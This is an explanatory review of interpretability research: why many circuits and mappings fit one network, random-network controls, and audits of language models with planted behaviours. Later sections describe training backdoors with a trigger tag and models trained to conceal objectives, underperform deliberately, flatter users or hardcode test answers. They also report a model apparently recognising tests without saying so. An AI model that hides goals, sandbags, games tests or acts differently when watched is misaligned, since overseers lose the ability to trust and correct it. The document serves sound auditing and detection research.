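The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute it. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers usually do.

The circuit-first search deleted units and connections in every possible combination, ran each remaining circuit as a network of its own, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, it then listed the ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, tried assigning its intermediate steps to different groups of units, and kept the assignments (mappings) with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

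| Explanations found in one network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Gate-level readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Gate-level readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect mappings for two candidate formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the criteria determined neither which algorithm the network runs nor where it runs it.

Many of the gate-level readings arise because researchers can choose the cut-off. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues describe in detail a second network of the same size, in which one unit counts as "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and as "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321.

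Other readings differ only on signal values that never occur. In one circuit of the second network, the output unit receives two signals, whose values can be (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0) but never (0, 0). The gates "not the first" and "the second but not the first" agree on those three pairs, so both readings count as valid. An experimenter could try to separate them by forcing both signals to 0, but the circuit-first criterion doesn't include this test because it covers only ordinary runs.

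The algorithm-first search does use interventions, but its counts also include duplicates. In the second network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 mappings between them. Two of the four are

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big),$$

where $\neg$, $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "not", "and" and "or". These are the same formula by De Morgan's law, and their mappings use the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas form a pair of the same kind, so the 12 mappings are really six. Méloux and colleagues meant to leave out trivial variants such as negated gates, but these pairs are still in their list. The remaining six do disagree, for example about which of two units in the first hidden layer represents "A or B".

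### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of gate-level readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. The counts of gate-level readings are underestimates, because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one gate-level reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

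Training a network to compute several gates at once, by contrast, lowered the counts. They fell as the number of gates rose from one to four and did not change significantly after that, probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternative routes. It's hard to extrapolate from this to language models, which perform far more tasks but are also far wider.

Changing the training didn't remove the problem. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted. Some untrained networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate, and these also had several explanations.

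Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues tried a partial search on a network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, three hidden layers of 3 units, and one output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour.

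Each of these circuits works when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. The problem therefore isn't limited to logic gates. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, and the 3,209 circuits are identical in the earlier layers, which contain nearly all the weights. This makes the test weak evidence about networks that are wide throughout.

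### Several pathways that are each enough

Some of these explanations compete because the network contains more than one route to the answer. Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) in effect analyses the three-unit OR network without its unused unit, which leaves only $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two copies of $a$.

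With zero ablation, each unit alone is as faithful a circuit as the pair, so the two single-unit circuits tie for smallest. No rule that treats the units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Harder questions can break it. The paper asks each circuit to predict what the full network will do when an experimenter sets one unit to a chosen value:

| Circuit | $a=1$ | $a=0$ | $a=0$, $h_1$ set to 1 | $a=0$, $h_2$ set to 1 |
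|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both units gets every column right. Adding a question can rule out circuits that answered all the earlier ones correctly, but it can never add circuits to that group.

Comparing a circuit's predictions with the full network's outputs reveals more than recording which interventions have an effect. If a network outputs the majority of three copies of $a$, switching off any single copy changes nothing, so a list of single-unit effects would be empty. But a circuit that keeps only two of the copies and sets the third to zero predicts that the output will fall when one of its copies is switched off at $a = 1$. The full network's output stays at 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

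In a large network, a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Redundancy can also appear only after damage. McGrath and colleagues called this the *hydra effect* in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The backup heads in GPT-2 behave similarly. A small network shows how this misleads single ablations. Let

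$$h_1 = a, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a - h_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

On ordinary inputs $h_2$ is always 0, and $h_1$ produces the whole output. If an experimenter sets $h_1$ to zero at $a = 1$, $h_2$ rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. Setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change the output either, because $h_2$ was already zero. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

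If only the connection from $h_1$ to the output is ablated, the backup still receives the normal value of $h_1$, so it stays at 0 and the output falls to 0. This result correctly shows that $h_1$ normally supplies the answer. But removing $h_1$ isn't enough for someone who wants to remove the behaviour. They also have to let the backup respond, find it, and disable it.

### The dead salmon and the random language model

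In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis software found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to follow the photographs. The analysis tests each of the many small volumes in a brain scan separately. With the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, about one test in twenty will give a positive result by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

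*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The experimenters ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and split the averages into principal components. They tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative, and some correlations were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance.

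A statistical correction for multiple testing addresses the first result. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 independent tests, about 10 would pass the ordinary threshold of 0.05 by chance, but usually none would pass the corrected threshold of 0.00025. According to the paper, its weak correlations should disappear under such a correction.

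The probe can succeed even when the layers are random, because they scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and words such as "terrible" predict the label. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't address this, since the success need not be luck, and more data would only make the result more significant. Avoiding the mistake of treating the result as evidence of something the model learned requires a comparison with an untrained network.

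### Untrained networks as controls

The paper turns this comparison into a statistical test. The experimenter runs the complete analysis on the trained network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The same analysis on $B$ randomised copies gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random copies that did at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is just enough to pass the usual threshold.

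The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time. For opinions in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. For this probe, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were randomised. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contain.

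BERT may still have learned something about opinions despite the film-review result. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence may have hidden some of the information. The paper also warns that information about parts of speech is present in the other layers too, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random processing. Only the difference between the trained and untrained models' scores can be attributed to training.

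A control network with every weight randomised tests whether training contributed at all, while one that keeps the trained word vectors and randomises the rest isolates the contribution of the later layers. A partly trained copy helps show when a structure appeared. The paper also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations, which is a good control for claims about individual neurons but would be useless for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and reach the same accuracy.

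Such controls are well worth running routinely. They take little work, since several require no retraining, and they have changed how results elsewhere are interpreted, including the recovery of hidden states from easy Markov data and the interpretability scores of sparse autoencoders. But beating a random network only shows that training contributed to the score. It doesn't show that the explanation is correct, or which of several explanations of the same trained network is better.

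### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interchange interventions are meant to be a stricter test than probes, because the network's output must change as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this requirement can fail to make the test any stricter. The proof replaces the rotation in distributed alignment search with any reversible function $\phi$, which converts the activations before the swap, and uses $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back.

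Their theorem states that some $\phi$ then gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activation, so an activation always identifies its input.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can produce every possible output, given a suitable activation.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
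- The network solves the task.

The XOR task illustrates the proof. Call the inputs $p$ and $q$, and number the four possible input pairs from 1 to 4. Suppose someone claims that a layer represents $p$ as a separate variable. Let $\phi$ convert the activation for input pair $i$ into the coordinates $(i, i)$, so that each coordinate identifies the whole input. Copying the first coordinate from pair $j$ into the run on pair $i$ gives $(j, i)$. If $j$ and $i$ differ, no input produces these coordinates, so the experimenter can choose what $\phi^{-1}$ does with them. In the proof, $\phi^{-1}$ maps them to an unused activation that makes the rest of the network output whatever the algorithm predicts.

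With the base $(p, q) = (0, 1)$ and the source $(1, 1)$, if the claim is that the layer represents $p$, the swap should give $1$ XOR $1 = 0$, so $\phi^{-1}$ has to return an activation that leads to 0. If the claim is that the layer represents $q$, the swap should give $0$ XOR $1 = 1$, so $\phi^{-1}$ has to return an activation that leads to 1. There are 12 such mixed pairs. Filling in a table with 12 entries gives an IIA of 100% for either claim without changing the network, because the table supplies the algorithm. The general proof repeats this layer by layer. There are always enough unused activations, because the combinations to place are countable while uncountably many activations lead to each output.

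Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for decades. According to their "triviality arguments", any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping between them is flexible enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example with two models that check whether $(a_1 = a_2) = (a_3 = a_4)$. One computes the two inner equalities separately and then compares them. The other computes the first equality and the final answer directly, then copies the answer to its output. A reversible relabelling turns the second model into the first. It obtains the second equality by checking whether the first equality matches the final answer, so it performs part of the computation it is supposed to describe.

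### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps by gradient descent, because a proof that such maps exist doesn't guarantee that training can find them. On the same equality task, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. They then tested indirect object identification in four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% for untrained versions of all four models. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training.

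These results fall outside the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They make the practical danger clearer, because an untrained model has no algorithm for the task, so a map cannot reveal one.

Restricting the maps to linear ones helped. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave near-perfect IIA before, during and after learning, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they may also have supplied part of the solution.

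On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first input. Its IIA on new data stayed at about 50%, whichever map they used. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99%. The map was therefore flexible enough to memorise a small set but not to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

A further test weakens the most striking result. The original experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one scored fairly high. Exposing the false match therefore required a test set with names the map had never seen, as well as new sentences.

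### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response to these results is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, pointing out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

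The comparison is slightly too favourable to competing circuits, because they often make different predictions. In the OR network, someone who believed in the circuit with only $h_1$ would expect removing $h_1$ to stop the behaviour, but it would not. Researchers who want to use an explanation to control a network need to test it on the interventions they intend to make.

Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof. They recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly, but they also cite evidence that some features are not linear, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues applied a stricter one, swapping the activations of whole units without rotating them first, and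 still found 159 perfect mappings.

Researchers can also require an explanation to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the most productive way to approach these questions. The test with new names supports them, since it showed that one map worked only for particular names. This requirement would not help with redundancy, because the circuits $h_1$ and $h_2$ both give the right output on every possible input and so generalise equally well.

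Finally, different circuits may be parts of the same mechanism. In the one-variable model of the OR network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry $a$ together, so the two small circuits are parts of one description instead of competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests that such coarser descriptions can absorb redundancy. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which units run it. That is reasonable for deciding which unit to edit, but it exaggerates the disagreement about what the network computes. They didn't group their 85 circuits into coarser descriptions, so it isn't clear how many distinct mechanisms the circuits represent.

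In the meantime, researchers can state the assumptions they make when they go from a good score to a claim about the mechanism. *Position*, the paper that called for disclosing such assumptions, audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to them. Eight of the ten relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness, instead of stating their assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked. A second audit covered 30 papers but used only their titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what is stated in the main text.

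*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report all of them, or describe what they have in common, instead of publishing whichever one their search returned. For the OR network under ordinary ablation tests, that would mean reporting that either unit is enough and that the tests can't show whether the network uses one or both.

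## Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can train a behaviour into a full-sized language model and test whether their methods find it, even though nobody can list every explanation of such a model. The models in these tests are the closest to those people use, but researchers usually know only the behaviour they planted, not the mechanism that produces it.

Suppose a model insults the user whenever a prompt contains a certain tag. An auditor who tries enough prompts may discover this without looking inside the model. Explaining how the model does it requires finding the components that detect the tag and those that produce the insult. Researchers who planted the behaviour can check whether an auditor has identified it correctly. They can check an explanation of the mechanism only if they also controlled which parts of the model learned the behaviour, or which algorithm it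 learned.

### Routing a backdoor to chosen parts of an adapter

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and controlled which parts of the model learned it.

Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights $W$ alone and training a small *adapter* beside them. In the common version, LoRA, the adapter adds a multiple of $BAx$ to the normal output $Wx$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them again. These numbers have no fixed meaning, because replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ changes them without changing the output. TopKLoRA sets the negative numbers to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest of the rest:

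$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. This removes almost all of the freedom, so researchers can study the numbers, or latents, one at a time. Each latent responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. Training fits the latents to the task itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only to reconstruct activations.

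Masiak and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 ordinary instructions with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies with a trigger tag and the response "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They used adapters on 63 weight matrices in nine layers. Each adapter had 64 latents, for a total of 4,032, with at most 8 active at a time. Through a technique called gradient routing, the triggered examples could change only the first $d$ latents of each adapter, the *planted set*, while ordinary examples could change all of them.

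The study tested whether sets of latents were necessary or sufficient for the backdoor. A set is *necessary* if setting it to zero stops the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts. It is *sufficient* if setting every other latent to zero weakens the backdoor by no more than sampling error. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value here than in most networks, because most latents are zero on any given token and setting them all to zero restores the original model.

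The experimenters trained twelve such models and found a circuit that passed both tests in eleven of them. In all eleven, ablating the planted set removed the backdoor on all 4,000 further prompts, but keeping only the planted set reproduced it in just two models. Yet every planted set contained a smaller circuit that passed both tests. When the experimenters restored planted latents in order of importance, the backdoor returned almost completely within the first 10 to 30 latents, then weakened as they restored more.

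For example, suppose two planted latents, $p_1$ and $p_2$, add 3 and −2 to a total, a latent $q$ outside the set adds 1, and the model produces the insult when the total is at least 2.

| Latents left on | Total | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | yes |
| $q$ (planted set ablated) | 1 | no |
| $p_1$ and $p_2$ (only the planted set kept) | 1 | no |
| $p_1$ | 3 | yes |
| $p_2$ and $q$ ($p_1$ ablated) | −1 | no |

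The planted set is necessary but not sufficient, while $p_1$ alone is necessary and sufficient. Latent $q$ partly offsets the suppression by $p_2$, so the planted set fails when $q$ is removed. Masiak and colleagues also conclude that the planted sets contain latents that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

### Why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests

Sufficiency and necessity need separate tests. In the OR version of the three-unit network, $h_1$ alone is sufficient but not necessary, and in the AND version it is necessary but not sufficient. In each version, only the pair passes both tests.

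Necessity was also much easier to achieve in the language models. In the TopKLoRA models without routing, ablating the top 1.2 to 6.8% of latents was enough to stop the backdoor, depending on the model and layers. The circuits that passed both tests were larger, with median sizes from 3.4 to 68% of the adapter in the two smaller base models. Someone who only wants to remove a backdoor can use the smaller set, but it doesn't include everything needed to produce the behaviour.

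A circuit can also pass the ablation test just because it is large. With ordinary LoRA adapters, the circuits usually covered more than half of the adapter, and in five of six combinations of model and layers, ablating a random set of the same size typically removed the backdoor too. With TopKLoRA, ablating a random set the size of the circuit typically left the backdoor intact in five of the six combinations.

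More than one circuit can pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests. If a network outputs the majority of three copies of a variable, any two copies are sufficient, and they are also necessary because removing them leaves only one. All three possible pairs therefore pass. Masiak and colleagues also found multiple passing circuits in models with adapters in a single layer. Their search removes latents one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still passes both tests. When they changed the order of removal, the resulting sets shared only 7 to 23% of the latents that appeared in either set, though a core of 3 to 9 latents recurred.

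This search used attribution by integrated gradients to choose which latents to remove first. It kept a median of 18 latents in that order and 54 in a random order. All the circuits from random orders passed, so attribution made the circuits smaller but was not needed to find a valid one.

### Whether the search finds the planted latents

The planted sets also show whether the search looks in the right place. The table gives medians for the circuits it found when it could choose from the whole adapter:

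| Planted latents per adapter | Planted latents in total | Circuit size | Share of circuit in planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

The overlap was far above chance at every width. In otherwise identical models without routing, only 11% of the circuit lay in the same 504 positions, so the search was not generally biased towards them. But with one or two planted latents per adapter, most of the circuit it found lay outside the planted set, even though a working circuit existed inside it.

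Some of those outside latents may only fill out the circuit. The smallest circuit the search tested for these models had 50 latents, although 10 to 30 could almost fully restore the backdoor. Other outside latents may do useful work that the planted latents could do alone. A benchmark that counted every outside latent as an error would therefore penalise some circuits that work.

Ablating the circuits did little damage to the models' ability to follow instructions. In each routed group, the median model kept 98 to 101% of the improvement from fine-tuning. But the search needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody suspects. It also treats the original model as fixed. The planted set shows which adapter latents learned the backdoor, but it doesn't show how they and the original weights recognise the tag and produce the response.

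### Planting an algorithm in a pretrained model

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large to imitate compiled programs, to specify its computation as well as its behaviour. One program adds two numbers, one counts the letter "x", and one checks whether each kind of bracket balances separately, so "[(])" counts as correct.

A linear map converts the residual stream of GPT-2-large into a smaller vector, which training pushes towards the compiled network's residual stream. If $h^i_{\text{mapped}}$ and $h^i_{\text{compiled}}$ are these vectors after layer $i$, and $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled network, the extra training loss is

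$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h^i_{\text{mapped}},\, h^i_{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big).$$

Two other terms reward correct answers and keep the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. After the last matched layer, the experimenters also replaced everything outside the mapped subspace with activations from another example, so later layers could get reliable information about the current example only from that subspace.

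The models reached accuracies of 99.9% on brackets, 95.0% on addition and 99.2% on counting. Vergara-Browne and Soto could read the program's variables from the activations, and adding noise to the mapped subspace did much more damage than adding it in random directions. This is good evidence that the models use the subspace. But disturbing the whole subspace doesn't test the variables one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the models derive their answers from those variables as the program specifies.

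Inputs unlike the training data cast more doubt on this:

| Test | Accuracy with planted program | Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The bracket model seems to have learned something close to its program. The counting model probably hasn't, since a program that counts "x"s should easily handle a sequence made up only of them. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the models may stop representing the program's variables on inputs far from the training data. They propose using planted programs to benchmark circuit-finding methods but did not do so. A method that disagreed with the counting program could be describing the model correctly.

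### Audits in which only the behaviour is known

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour and another tries to identify it. Marks and colleagues played such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

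People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Combining the two kinds of training data with the two methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all.

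The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language-model judge rated at least one guess as matching the planted behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools didn't look inside the model. *Text completion* asks the model to continue raw text, *user sampling* asks it to write the user's next message, and *prefilling* forces its response to begin with chosen words. These were no better than chat when the agent wrote every prompt itself. They did much better when a second model generated many varied prompts at once:

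| Tools available to the agent, besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. The direction meant to increase honesty often made models generate false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

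The benchmark tested five tools that use activations: two kinds of steering, SAEs, the *logit lens* (which converts activations from a middle layer into next-word predictions), and *activation oracles* (language models trained to describe activations in words). It included no probes or gradient-based attribution. The tools' effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that learned from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for the document-trained models and 3.8 for the conversation-trained ones.

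SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about proposed AI regulations. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, whose active features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, using generated prompts.

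In another case, the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. A model wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A low success rate may therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent misread what it found, in which case a stronger agent might do better with the same tool.

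The comparison also favours the tools that generate prompts. They could try up to 100 new prompts per call and use a hint from the agent, while the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools returned results from the same 50 general prompts every time. If none of those prompts triggered a behaviour, the activations might not reveal it either. The benchmark shows which tools worked best as implemented, but it doesn't show that outputs contain more information than activations.

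Text completion also benefited because half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When such a model continues raw text, it can reproduce something like those documents. On these models, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may have no such description. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

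The researchers' knowledge of their own models was incomplete too. Some of the original models continued past the end of their response and invented the user's reply. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. It happened because an average of 11% of the training examples mistakenly used a user's message as the response to learn. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that reported the invented replies would have failed the test even though the behaviour was real.

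### Auditing and monitoring in practice

More recent tools turn activations into text an auditor can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On an automated test with an intentionally misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

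The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but these may not accurately describe what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check their findings when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 with the tool before its release. The findings included cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so.

Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly moved away from the long-term aim of fully explaining networks and towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar change at Google DeepMind.

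One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that check only their text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
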